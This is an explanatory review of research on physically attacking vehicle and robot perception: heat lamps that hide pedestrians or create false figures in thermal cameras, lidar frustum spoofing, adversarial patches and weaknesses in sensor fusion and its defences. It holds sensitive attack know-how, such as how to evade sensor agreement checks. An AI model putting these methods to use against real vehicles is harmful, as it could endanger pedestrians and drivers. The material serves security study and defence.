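The paper's summary describes the fall in pedestrian detection as 50%, but none of the three detectors fell by that amount, either as a share of its original score or in percentage points. Faster R-CNN lost at least 63 points. The two YOLO detectors lost less, but they were already poor at finding pedestrians in clean images. That also makes the miss rates for CLAHE and BBHE hard to interpret. Some of those misses probably have nothing to do with the attack, but the paper doesn't report how many pedestrians the detectors missed with these methods when there was no lamp.

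Cars were generally easier to detect under attack. With CLAHE, for example, the detectors missed 31% to 46% of them. A car is large enough to cover several regions of the image, and the lamp affects each region differently.

YOLOv8's score fell steadily as the lamp got hotter, while the other two scores fell more abruptly. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest this is because YOLOv8's original training included images with altered brightness and contrast. If they are right, more such training might be a useful defence, but they did not test it.

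### A false shape that appears after the lamp has gone

A thermal camera without a shutter uses the scene to estimate each pixel's drift. It averages what each pixel records over a cycle that usually lasts 2 to 5 minutes, then calculates an offset to remove the drift. This works on a moving car because objects keep passing through the view and largely average out.

If a hot lamp stays in one part of the view, its signal does not average out, so the camera treats it as drift and overcorrects the affected pixels. After the car drives away, the correction remains until a later calibration replaces it, leaving a dark patch in the image. If the attacker shapes the heat source like a person, the patch has the same shape.

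The false shape also becomes stronger after the lamp has gone, because the camera introduces the new correction gradually. The researchers describe this with a weighted moving average:

I_t = ωI_new + (1 − ω)I_(t−1)

I_t is the pixel's value after the current step, I_(t−1) is its value one step earlier, I_new is the value it is approaching, and ω is the weight of that new value. For the T2S, ω is about 0.2, so each step closes about a fifth of the remaining gap. A pixel going from 120 to 70 reaches 110 after one step and about 86 after five. The remaining share of the gap after n steps is 0.8ⁿ, which falls to 0.1% after about 31 steps (ln 0.001/ln 0.8 ≈ 31).

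Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that the T2S took 30.9 seconds to reach this point, so each step apparently lasts about a second. The XK-C130 took 41 seconds and the Boson nearly three minutes. The car may be far from the lamp by the time the false person is clearly visible, which would make the cause hard to trace.

The heat source had to reach at least 60°C to leave a measurable mark, so people standing in front of the camera shouldn't leave one. Direct sunlight or a hot exhaust pipe can cause the same fault without any attacker.

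The researchers also drew such dark figures into the 3,749 images of the FLIR test set and counted the attack as successful if the detector reported the figure as a pedestrian. The best success rates were 93.9% for YOLOv5, 91.3% for YOLOv8 and 100% for Faster R-CNN. A figure shown crossing the road worked better than one facing the camera, probably because its arms and legs were easier to make out. The most effective figures were close to the average height of the pedestrians in the training images, 118 pixels.

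A dark figure can pass for a person in a thermal image. People can be cooler than sunlit ground, so a detector trained on daytime images may have learned to accept dark figures as well as bright ones.

### Reflections that keep their shape

The attack on the lens uses flare, as the stereo attack with two lamps sometimes did. The heat source's reflection inside the lens forms a fainter second image, called a ghost, directly across the image centre. If the centre is at (x_o, y_o) and the source at (x_s, y_s), the ghost appears at

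(x_g, y_g) = (2x_o − x_s, 2y_o − y_s)

In an image of 640 by 512 pixels with its optical centre at (320, 256), a lamp at (500, 300) produces a ghost at (140, 212).

In an ordinary colour camera, a ghost usually takes the polygonal shape of the aperture, the opening that admits light. In the thermal camera, it kept the outline of the heat source, so a person-shaped source produced a person-shaped ghost. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute this to the round aperture of thermal cameras and to lens materials that scatter little long-wave infrared. The aperture can't fully explain the result, because a round opening would turn a badly blurred reflection into a round spot, so the reflected image must also be fairly sharp when it reaches the detector array.

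A ghost is bright and disappears when the lamp does, unlike the mark left by calibration. In simulated tests on the FLIR images, ghosts from a source at 80°C fooled all three detectors at least 90% of the time, whatever the figure's pose.

The equalization and lens attacks interfere with each other. A lamp hot enough to produce a strong ghost also stretches the range of the image, and if the camera responds linearly, the ghost fades along with the real pedestrians. The researchers therefore set the Boson's plateau limit low enough to avoid linear behaviour when studying the ghosts. According to their slides, ghosts on the T2S and XK-C130 were too weak to cause a false detection.

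### Tests on the road

The outdoor tests are better evidence than the edited images because they used real lamps and cameras. The researchers mounted the cameras on a small ground vehicle and then, for the equalization and calibration attacks, on a car.

In the first equalization test, the cameras stayed still while a pedestrian crossed 5 to 12 metres in front of them at night, with the lamp 5 metres away. Without the lamp, all three detectors found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time. With the lamp, they never found the pedestrian in images from the T2S or the Boson. In images from the XK-C130, which has a proprietary equalization method, Faster R-CNN still found the pedestrian 46% of the time at 5 metres and 26% at 12 metres.

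The daytime test gave the same result as at night for the T2S and the Boson. Bhupathiraju and colleagues conclude that changes in ambient light don't affect the attack, but their figures for the XK-C130 suggest otherwise. Faster R-CNN missed the pedestrian in that camera's images 24% to 51% of the time by day, compared with 54% to 74% at night. The difference may be due to temperature instead of light, since the scene was about 5 degrees warmer by day.

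In the main driving test, the car drove at 40 kilometres per hour towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp, starting from 50 metres away. To test for false obstacles, the researchers first exposed the cameras to the lamp while the car was parked, then drove 500 metres at the same speed. The last column gives the lowest rate among the three detectors.

| Camera | Pedestrian missed by YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 | Pedestrian missed by Faster R-CNN | False obstacle detected |
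|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | 100% | At least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 100% | 93% | At least 91.8% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% over all three detectors | (included at left) | At least 83.6% |

The results on the ground vehicle at 10 kilometres per hour were similar, so the attacks evidently don't depend on a very slow vehicle. Faster R-CNN missed the pedestrian 94% of the time with the T2S and 90% with the Boson, and the two YOLO detectors missed it every time with both cameras. False obstacles appeared in at least 94.6% of cases with the T2S, 81% with the XK-C130 and 61% with the Boson.

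The researchers don't report how often the detectors found the pedestrian during the same drive without the lamp. At 50 metres a person is small in the image, so the detectors would probably have missed the pedestrian some of the time anyway. The missing baseline matters little where the miss rate is 100%, because the detectors failed even in the last few metres, where they had worked well in the earlier test. It matters more for the XK-C130, because some of its misses could be ordinary failures at long range.

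A car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop. If the thermal detector misses the pedestrian throughout the approach, a car that relies on it would not brake in time. However, the researchers tested only detection, without connecting the detectors to the brakes or to a program that tracks objects from frame to frame.

The Boson's result also depends on its settings. For the night test with the crossing pedestrian, Bhupathiraju and colleagues manually set its plateau limit above all the pixel counts to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. They don't say whether they kept this setting for the drive. They report no such adjustment for the T2S, so its result is better evidence that a camera can be vulnerable as sold.

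All the outdoor tests took place at scene temperatures between 26°C and 33°C. On a cold night, the difference in raw value between a person's skin and the ground would be larger to begin with, so the same lamp might leave enough contrast for a detector. Thick clothing would reduce the person's contrast with the ground, because its outer surface is cooler than skin.

### How close the lamp has to be

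The lamp can dim a pedestrian in the thermal image from many metres away, but the other two effects required it to be much closer. For the calibration tests, it was half a metre from the T2S and the XK-C130, and 3 metres from the Boson, which can't focus on nearby objects. For the ghosts, it was 1 to 2 metres away.

In the stationary calibration tests at night, the false person eventually fooled the detectors 100% of the time with the T2S and XK-C130 cameras, and 90% of the time with the Boson. By day, the attack needed longer exposures, and the Boson's rate fell to 73%. Warm surfaces make a faint shape harder to see, so the false person has to be darker.

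The attacker does not have to time the exposure to match the calibration exactly, because ending it 10 seconds too early or too late weakened the mark only slightly. Keeping a hot object in one place in the camera's view for long enough is probably harder. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this while a car waits at a traffic light, but they exposed the cameras in a controlled setting. Positioning a lamp half a metre from a camera on the roof of a stranger's car would be difficult, and the lamp would be easy to notice.

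Software that tracks objects over time might also recognise that the person is false. The 500-metre drive took 45 seconds at 40 kilometres per hour. A mark caused by a fixed correction should keep the same position and size in the image for that whole time, whereas a real pedestrian would grow larger as the car approached and then leave the view. The researchers scored individual images, so their results don't show whether a tracking system would reject the figure.

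The ghosts were the least practical of the attacks. With the Boson stationary at night, Faster R-CNN always detected the ghost as a person. The two YOLO detectors also always did so with the lamp at 2 metres, but their rates were only 76% and 61% at 1 metre. With the vehicle moving at just 2.5 kilometres per hour, the rates fell to 76% for Faster R-CNN, 28% for YOLOv5 and 24% for YOLOv8. The ghost's position depends on the lamp's position in the image, so the attacker would have to keep adjusting the lamp as the vehicle approached.

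Bhupathiraju and colleagues estimate that a heat source twice as wide could produce a ghost of the same size from farther away, at 4.5 metres. They mention exhaust manifolds as possible sources, but they did not test this on the road.

### Three proposed corrections

The researchers wrote a correction for each fault. The one for dimming looks for a sharp spike at the hot end of the pixel counts and leaves those pixels out when it sets the brightness scale. In the earlier example, this would lower the maximum from 9,500 back to 7,500 and raise the pedestrian's brightness from 43 back to 164. They tested it on 100 images of a motionless pedestrian beside the lamp at each of four distances. Faster R-CNN found the pedestrian in 96.3% of images at 20 metres, 98.1% at 15 metres, and 100% at 10 and 5 metres.

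The method also has to handle ordinary heat sources. On 565 FLIR images with natural heat sources such as sunlight, it produced nearly the same picture as normal plateau equalization, with an average similarity score of 0.96, where 1 means identical. The paper doesn't report how well detectors performed on those images.

For the calibration fault, the method counts how many frames in a row each pixel's average offset has increased. If the count passes a threshold, the camera stops updating that pixel until the offset begins to fall. This removed the false shape from a recording made with the Boson. When a pedestrian stood in view for five minutes, small body movements kept resetting the count, so updates paused for only 3.6 seconds. Faster R-CNN still detected the person with 92% confidence.

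The third method suppresses ghosts by finding any region with a raw value of about 9,500 or more and darkening the pixels directly opposite. It removed the ghost in every test. People are too cool to reach that value, so they don't cause darkening in the opposite half of the image.

But a real pedestrian might be standing where the ghost would appear. With a hot exhaust pipe at (500, 300) in the example image, the method would darken the area around (140, 212), including anyone there. An attacker could try to arrange this and use the correction to hide people. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report no test of this case.

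The researchers didn't test any of the three corrections against an adaptive attack. They derived the thresholds from the behaviour of their own lamp and tested them mainly against that lamp. An attacker who knew the rules would look for a heat source that doesn't produce a sharp spike, or one whose output varies enough to reset the frame counter. Such attacks may be weak or impractical, but the reported success rates of 96% to 100% don't establish that.

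According to the slides, correcting one fault alone can make another worse, since an image that keeps its contrast also shows ghosts more clearly. A camera would therefore need all three corrections, but the paper evaluates them separately.

Existing countermeasures have drawbacks. A lens hood reduces ghosts but narrows the field of view. A plateau limit that adapts to the scene makes linear behaviour less common, but a very hot object can still cause it. A camera that calibrates against a closed shutter should be less exposed to the calibration attack, because the shutter blocks the lamp during calibration. However, closing the shutter interrupts imaging, which is a disadvantage on a moving vehicle.

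Most robot builders can't install the new corrections, because equalization and calibration run on software inside the camera. In the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat sources* (2026), Sara Rampazzi, who leads the research group, says the data are already wrong by the time they reach the drone or car. The group informed the manufacturers, but she doesn't expect a reply, since companies tend to keep these algorithms secret. Without the manufacturers' help, a builder can still compare the thermal image with data from another sensor, but the same study found that simply combining thermal and colour images in one model did not remove the problem.

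### Electromagnetic interference

An attacker can also corrupt a thermal image without using heat. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attack against Infrared Thermal Imaging Sensor*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) directed radio-frequency energy at a thermal camera's electronics. According to a summary by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, this interrupted data transmission and caused errors in the data.

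*SoK: Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long et al., 2026), a review of more than 80 papers, explains how such attacks work. A wire or circuit track inside the device acts as an antenna and picks up a voltage, which adds to the real signal. If the added voltage is large enough, the receiving circuit reads a 0 as a 1, or the reverse. In a 14-bit thermal image, an error in the lowest bit changes a pixel's value by 1, which nobody would notice, but an error in the highest bit changes it by 8,192, so a pedestrian pixel at 7,250 would jump to 15,442.

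An attacker can disrupt a device with little knowledge of its timing, but needs much more to produce a chosen false value. The review finds that most of these attacks still require physical access or a position close to the target. Researchers often assume that stronger amplifiers and better antennas would extend the range, but few have tested this. Metal enclosures and good grounding generally reduce the energy that reaches the electronics, so the camera's housing and wiring matter more against these attacks than its image processing.

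## What happens to a combined system when one sensor is wrong

A second sensor can defend against an attack on the first, as engineers often expect, but this depends on how the software combines conflicting data. If a heat lamp dims a pedestrian in the thermal image, a vehicle with thermal and colour cameras could still find the person in the intact colour image. However, most fusion methods are designed for ordinary, accidental sensor errors, and an attacker can exploit this through a single channel.

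### How one confident sensor can outweigh another

The classic way to combine two measurements of the same distance is inverse-variance weighting. Each sensor supplies a distance x and a standard deviation σ, which describes the usual size of its errors, and the more precise sensor gets more weight:

x_fused = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a pedestrian is 5 metres away. The colour channel gives a distance of 5 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. An attacker has made the depth camera report 50 metres, with its usual standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The depth reading gets 100 times the weight of the colour reading, so the fused answer is (5 + 5,000)/101, or 49.6 metres, which is almost 45 metres too far. The fused standard deviation is 1/√101, just under 0.1 metres, so it doesn't reflect the error.

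Inverse-variance weighting works very well when the errors are independent, average to zero and are as large as the standard deviations indicate. An attack violates these conditions. A depth sensor times a false echo as precisely as a real one, so the standard deviation stays small even though the distance is wrong.

Allowing for complete failures works better against accidental faults than against attacks. Suppose the depth camera produces a meaningless value 1% of the time and the colour estimate does so 5% of the time. A gap of 45 metres is far too large for ordinary noise, so one of them must have failed, and the odds are about 5 to 1 that it was the colour estimate. The system would therefore again choose 50 metres. But an attacker chooses which sensor fails, and would do best to choose the one the system relies on most. With three sensors, the system could take the middle value, which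 an attacker can't shift far without controlling two of them.

Neural networks usually learn how much weight to give each sensor, rather than calculating it from variances. In early fusion, the first layer multiplies each pixel's red, green, blue and heat values by weights that are fixed after training. If heat was the best clue to a pedestrian in the training images, its weight will be large, and will stay large even when the heat value is wrong.

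Many middle-fusion models recalculate the channel weights for each image from the features. In a simplified version, each channel gets a weight proportional to eˢ, where s is the strength of its features. If both channels have a strength of 1, each gets half the weight. If a false heat pattern raises the thermal strength to 4, the thermal channel gets 95% of the weight. An attacker can therefore increase a channel's influence by making the false pattern stronger.

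### False heat images in fused detectors

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested their heat-lamp attacks on two models that combine colour and thermal images. One was an early-fusion version of Faster R-CNN. The other, DAMSDet, is a middle-fusion model that uses a transformer to select features from whichever channel is more useful for each object. Both models scored at least 0.94 for pedestrians on clean images. The researchers then added the lamp's effects to thermal images from the FLIR driving dataset and left the colour images unchanged.

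| Effect of the heat lamp | Early-fusion Faster R-CNN | DAMSDet |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in pedestrian mAP, lamp at 240°C and 3 metres | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Fall in car mAP, same lamp | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Ghost images detected as pedestrians, at most | 91.1% | 98.0% |

The early-fusion model's pedestrian score fell to between 0.14 and 0.20, although the colour images were intact. The thermal-only Faster R-CNN had fallen below 0.1, so adding colour helped very little. The researchers suggest that pedestrian detection suffered more than car detection because pedestrians normally stand out more in thermal images than in colour. They don't report results for a colour-only detector on the same images, which would show whether the fused model did worse than one using colour alone. The paper's summary gives the fusion models' loss as 45%, which matches neither pedestrian figure nor their average.

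DAMSDet's detection dropped much less than the other model's when the lamp dimmed real pedestrians, but it accepted slightly more of the false ones. How it selects features may explain both results. A dimmed pedestrian has weak thermal features, so the model can use colour features instead. A bright ghost has strong thermal features, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues say that ghosts overwhelm the selection, particularly because DAMSDet is designed to favour thermal features on the assumption that colour fails in bad light. Even with the lamp at 100°C, ghosts fooled both models at least 82.6% of the time.

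Colour input gave more protection against the dark marks that the lamp leaves by upsetting the camera's calibration. The marks' best success rates were 56.4% and 69.7% on the two fusion models, compared with more than 90% on the thermal-only detectors. Still, 18 seconds of exposure from 1.5 metres was enough to produce a false pedestrian more than half the time.

All these fusion results come from synthesised images. The road tests used only thermal detectors, so they didn't measure how a fused system behaves on a moving car.

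### Patches in the colour image

In most systems that combine a camera with lidar, the lidar contributes more to finding objects in three dimensions. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fusion is Not Enough* that changing only the colour image can still mislead such systems. They used adversarial patches to attack six camera-lidar models and one camera-only model on nuScenes driving recordings, and gave the fusion models the correct lidar data throughout.

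The researchers first mapped which parts of the image each model was sensitive to. They combined the original image x with an adversarial pattern p:

x′ = (1 − M)x + Mp

The mask M sets how much of the pattern p appears at each place, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program adjusts p and M together to minimise the detection scores plus a penalty on the size of M, so the mask stays large only where the pattern lowers the scores enough to outweigh the penalty. Cheng and colleagues classified a model as object-sensitive if the mask's average value was more than three times as high on objects as on the background, and as globally sensitive otherwise.

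Two of the seven models were globally sensitive, meaning a patch on a road or wall could hide nearby objects. Such patches reduced these two models' mAP from 0.824 to 0.353. In one example, a patch on the road made BEVFusion-PKU miss nearby objects but did not affect DeepInteraction. A patch attached to the target worked on all seven models, reducing the target's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156.

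In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a false colour pattern hid an object even though the lidar points were correct. The false features pass through the network's layers and corrupt the merged features from which the model makes its prediction. The attack is white-box, and the team also tested patches in simulation and in the physical world. Background patches affected some models less than others, which suggests that a builder can limit the damage by choosing a design in which these patches have little influence. However, none of the designs tested protected an object that carried the patch itself.

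Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, that colour contributed more than lidar to the success of an object designed to mislead both sensors. One likely reason is that an attacker can change thousands of colour values on a printed surface almost freely, whereas the lidar records far fewer points on it.

### Attacks on colour and depth separately

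Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, attacked the colour channel, the depth channel and both together. Their target, RCFusion, names household objects from RGB-D images, which combine colour with depth. Two networks process the channels separately, and a third merges their features from several layers. These are its accuracies without an attack:

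| Input | Household objects | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| Colour only | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Depth only | 82.0% | 40.4% |

Depth alone does poorly in the cluttered scenes because many of the objects, such as a ball and an orange, have nearly the same shape.

The digital attack repeatedly made small changes to every pixel to lower the correct class's score relative to the highest-scoring wrong class. Small changes to colour alone reduced accuracy to zero, as did changes to colour and depth together. Attacking depth alone required larger changes to do the same.

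Zheng and colleagues explain this by comparing the layers inside each network. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two layers group the same images together. The depth network's layers resembled each other more than the colour network's layers did. They conjecture that the depth network has therefore learned a simpler, smoother function, which small changes disturb less. The comparison fits this idea but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't make a colour network smoother and test whether it became more robust.

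The result also has limited relevance to false distances. RCFusion works from a picture of which way each surface faces, computed from the depth image, and this picture stays the same if the whole object moves closer or farther away. A recognition system can ignore such a shift, but a robot that has to stop in front of the object needs the correct distance, so robustness in this test doesn't imply that false depth is harmless to navigation. Zhou and colleagues report that their two lamps stopped a commercial drone despite its sensor fusion.

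The researchers then placed adversarial patches in the colour image, with a new patch for each image, which is the worst case for the defender. RCFusion was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary colour network, and its advantage shrank as the patches grew. They did not attack depth in this test because they assumed an attacker would need to build a solid object to change it. The attacks with lamps and lasers show that light can also change depth readings, at least on some sensors.

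The same weakness appears in models that combine colour and thermal images to label every pixel of a scene. Zheng and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Yu, Lee and colleagues in which attacks on one channel at a time defeated such models.

*Beyond the Patch* (2026) attacks visuomotor policies, which turn camera images directly into a robot's movements. It uses a solid object instead of a flat patch, and optimises the object to mislead the policy as the camera moves around it. The attack transferred from simulation to the real world and worked better than flat patches. If a robot also has a depth camera, a solid object changes both the colour image and the depth reading, so a successful attack doesn't show which one caused the error.

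### False lidar points in line with a real car

The best evidence that a second sensor can add security comes from Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. When they put false lidar points on an empty stretch of road, three of the four camera-lidar models they tested detected a car that wasn't there less than about 5% of the time, because nothing in the camera image matched the points. The fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

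The same researchers then found a way around this protection. A single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance, so the box around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region extending outwards from the camera, called a frustum. A cluster of lidar points anywhere in that region matches the same box. The object's size in the image does little to narrow down the distance, since a car 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres fills the same part of the image as an object 2.3 metres wide at 32 metres.

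In the frustum attack, a laser adds false points in front of or behind a real car, along the same line of sight. In one example, 20 points scattered about 7 metres behind a car were enough to mislead a fusion model, although the real car had 238 points. The model allows only one object per frustum, so it reported the car at the false position and nothing at the real one. The attacker needs to know roughly where the target car is but doesn't need access to the model. Points scattered at random worked about as well as points in the outline of a car.

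Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on KITTI recordings, against three lidar-only and four camera-lidar models. They excluded cars that a model had missed before the attack. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, some combination of point count and distance created a false car. At 35 metres, some combination hid about half the real cars from every model except EPNet. These figures are for the best of many combinations, not the success rate of a single attempt, and a real attacker can't try them all on a passing car.

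A single false detection may not matter, because vehicles track objects over time. The researchers' tracker predicted each car's next position and rejected measurements too far from the prediction, so they moved the false points gradually. At a simulated intersection, the tracker accepted eight of ten false clusters over two seconds, creating a false car that appeared to accelerate towards the vehicle, with a predicted collision just over one second away. On a motorway at 25 metres per second, five false clusters in one second made the car in front appear to pull away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up.

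They also added false points to recorded data, ran the driving system Apollo on the result and replayed its commands in a simulator, where the car made an emergency stop in the middle of the lane. In the physical demonstration, they moved false points closer and farther away in line with a real car, but the laser and the attacked lidar stood still. Miroslav Pajic, who leads the research group, says in *WARNING* (2022), a Pratt School of Engineering news article about the study, that few people would bother to attack ordinary cars this way but that military vehicles are at greater risk.

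### Checking whether the sensors agree

An agreement check compares the sensors directly and raises an alarm if they differ too much. For two distances, it can calculate

g = (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

and raise an alarm if g exceeds 6.63, which ordinary noise should cause only 1% of the time. In the weighting example, where colour gives 5 metres and depth gives 50, g is about 2,000, so the check can't miss the attack. But if the attacker moves the depth reading only to 7.5 metres, g is 6.2 and there is no alarm. The fused answer is then almost 7.5 metres. The less precise sensor determines how large an error can pass unnoticed, and the more precise one still determines the answer.

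At ten comparisons a second, a 1% false alarm rate means a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every 28 hours if the errors were independent, but they usually aren't, because rain or a reflective surface can distort many consecutive measurements.

A frustum attack avoids this kind of check because the camera has no distance measurement of its own to compare. One published defence, LIFE, matches objects and individual features between the camera and the lidar. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that LIFE would miss their attack because it does much of the comparison in the camera's two-dimensional view, where the false points fit. They add that LIFE's developers concede it can't detect false points behind or very near real objects. They did not run LIFE to test their argument.

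They did test three other defences, which check the lidar data instead of comparing it with the camera:

- **CARLO**, which looks for laser beams that appear to pass through a detected object, left at least 99.7% of the successful attacks on camera-lidar models intact.
- **SVF**, which adds information from the lidar's front view to the detector, left 90.3% of them intact on the one lidar-only model they tested.
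- **ShadowCatcher**, which examines the empty area behind an object, left 58% to 91% intact on the camera-lidar models. It also rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects, which makes it unusable in this form.

The source code for these defences wasn't available, so the researchers rebuilt them. Their version of ShadowCatcher performed worse than its developers had reported, partly because the original tests used the true positions of objects, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have.

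An attacker can also exploit the checks themselves. Hallyburton and colleagues placed points behind a real car so that laser beams appeared to pass through it. CARLO, one such check, then deleted the car as a false object. With 200 points, this worked more than 40% of the time at 50 metres.

Pajic suggests checking the lidar against stereo cameras, which also measure distance. This works better when the lenses are farther apart. With the small stereo camera from the earlier example (fB = 84), moving a car from 25 to 32 metres changes its disparity by only 0.7 pixels, which could easily be a matching error. With lenses half a metre apart and the same focal length of 700 pixels, the change is 3 pixels, which is much easier to detect. In the Pratt School of Engineering article, Spencer Hallyburton says that protecting the whole vehicle would take several pairs of cameras. He adds that no software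 has been validated well enough to decide whether lidar and stereo data agree, or what to do when they don't.

### Rejecting unusual inputs and retraining the model

A check can also look for unusual combinations inside the fusion model. Zheng and colleagues describe each image by 100 numbers that RCFusion calculates from colour and depth together. For each kind of object, they average these numbers over the training images to find a typical point C. The system rejects a new image if

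‖R(x) − C‖ > β

where R(x) is the new image's set of numbers, C belongs to the object that the model has named, and β is a threshold. They set β so that it would reject 10% of ordinary images. A sorting robot with this setting would put aside about one ordinary object in ten.

They also tested an adaptive attack that searches for an image the model misclassifies but doesn't reject. To make this search possible, they replaced the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve. When the attack could change the whole image, the defended model's accuracy still fell to zero, but this took larger changes than it did without the defence. Accuracy also fell more slowly against adaptive patches. It rose at first, because the researchers count rejecting an attacked image as a correct answer, and the system rejected many images with small patches. Counting rejections as correct is fair if someone can inspect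 the rejected images, but if a robot has to stop each time, the attacker may still have succeeded.

A version built on AlexNet, an older network, withstood the attacks better than the main version, but its accuracy without attacks was only 83.7% on household objects and 65.2% in cluttered scenes. The rejection method usually helped little on a network with only one channel, which suggests that the combined features are important to the method.

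Adversarial training on both channels was less effective. Zheng and colleagues trained RCFusion on images with attacked colour and depth and found only a small improvement. They also report that when Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method on object detectors with several sensors, both accuracy and robustness fell, whether the training strengthened the channels separately or together. One possible reason is that a model trained to resist false colour relies more on the other channel, which then becomes the easier target.

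Many designers instead prepare a model for sensor faults by dropping or corrupting channels during training. The software blanks one channel at random, or adds noise to it, and the model learns to manage with the rest:

minimise over θ: E[ L( F_θ(a·x₁, b·x₂), y ) ]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two channels, and a and b are each set randomly to 0 or 1, but never both to 0. F_θ is the model, y is the correct answer, and L measures the error. This training should help when a camera fails, because it includes blank images. But a ghost or a cluster of false lidar points isn't blank, and the training doesn't teach the model to ignore it. Training with random noise has a similar limitation. Cheng and colleagues point out that Kim and Ghosh's 2019 study of fusion models with noisy camera input dealt mainly with random noise, not physical attacks. A convincing test would use a new attack that is optimised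 against the retrained model and leaves the attacked channel looking normal.

The accuracies for RCFusion give a rough idea of how much accuracy a system loses when it has to ignore a channel. Accuracy drops from 95.0% to 88.7% on household objects without depth, and from 91.5% to 40.4% in cluttered scenes without colour. No training method can restore information that the remaining sensor never recorded, so ignoring a suspicious channel works much better for some pairs of sensors than for others.

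Patch removal fills in suspicious areas of the image before fusion. Against patterns worn to hide people from thermal cameras, it lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the attack was not adapted to the defense. It may work better against a printed patch on a road, where the patch covers little that matters. It can also erase a real sign or a person in patterned clothing, so a builder would have to measure detection on clean images too. Patch removal does not help against a heat lamp that dims the whole thermal image, because there is no patch to find.

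### When one sensor is rightly alone

A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road may appear only in the thermal image, as does a false detection caused by a heat lamp. An agreement check between sensors cannot distinguish the two, so a rule that rejects unconfirmed detections would also discard pedestrians that the thermal camera was added to detect.

Whether the vehicle should brake when only the thermal sensor detects a person depends partly on how much worse it is to hit someone than to stop unnecessarily. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad, the vehicle should brake whenever p, the probability that the detection is a real person, satisfies 1,000p > 1 − p, which means p is above about 0.1%. Braking would therefore usually be right even if most of these detections were false. An attacker can then stop the vehicle almost at will by faking such detections. The threshold would have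 to be higher on a fast road, where a sudden stop may cause a collision from behind.

Slowing down is often a better first response than an emergency stop. At a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, reducing the speed from 40 to 20 kilometres per hour shortens the stopping distance from about 10 metres to less than 3. Slowing down also gives the software time to check whether the figure grows in the image as the vehicle approaches, the way a real pedestrian would.

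Another sensor may show whether a detected pedestrian is real, but not in all conditions. As Bhupathiraju and colleagues note, lidar loses range and accuracy in fog and rain, which is when a thermal camera is most useful. Radar works better in such weather but can't show fine detail, so the lack of a radar detection is weak evidence that the pedestrian isn't real.

The lamp can also make the thermal and colour images agree when both are wrong. The pedestrian in dark clothes on the unlit road is already invisible in the colour image. If the lamp dims the person enough to disappear from the thermal image too, both images show an empty road, and a check that compares them raises no alarm.

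## Objects that deceive two kinds of sensor at once

A single object can mislead both sensors, so an attacker can make two channels agree on a wrong answer even without a dark road and a heat lamp. An agreement check raises no alarm if both channels place a wall 50 metres away when it is 5 metres away, or if both detectors report that an occupied road is empty.

To evade a check that compares colour and thermal detections, an object must fool both detectors in the same frames. Suppose a jacket hides its wearer from each detector in 80% of frames, and the misses are independent. Both detectors miss the person in 64% of frames, but only one does in another 32%, and the check could raise an alarm in any of those.

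An object that deceives two kinds of sensor is harder to make than one that deceives a single kind, because one surface has to satisfy two physical constraints. Printing barely changes the heat a thermal camera records or the shape a lidar measures. Insulation and metal film change the heat, but the attacker can't freely choose their colour.

### From two patterns to one surface

The simplest approach combines a separate pattern for each camera. AdvB is the earliest physical attack of this kind, according to Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. It uses printed paper for the colour camera and small bulbs for the thermal camera, like those Zhu and colleagues tested on thermal detectors in 2021. It works only within about 30° of straight ahead. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for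 attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) also combines two patterns by pasting a cold patch onto a poster with an irregular, coloured QR code.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, cut patches from a single material, white insulation, which appears white to a colour camera and cool to a thermal camera. They couldn't vary the colour or the temperature, so they optimised the outline, which both cameras record.

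The attack is black-box. A program pastes candidate outlines onto a colour image and a thermal image of the same person, reads the two detectors' confidence scores, and builds new outlines from the best ones. For each channel it calculates

D = (s₀ − s)/(s₀ − q)

where s₀ is the score without the patch, s is the score with it, and q is the confidence needed to report a person. D exceeds 1 once the person is hidden. The program ranks outlines by the smaller of the two D values, so success in one channel can't compensate for failure in the other.

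Suppose q is 0.7 and the original scores are 0.95 for colour and 0.9 for thermal. One outline lowers them to 0.5 and 0.8, which gives D values of 1.8 and 0.5. Another lowers both to 0.68, which gives 1.08 and 1.1. The first outline has the higher total, but only the second hides the person from both detectors. When the researchers ranked outlines by the total instead, the attack's success rate fell from 73.3% to 50.8%.

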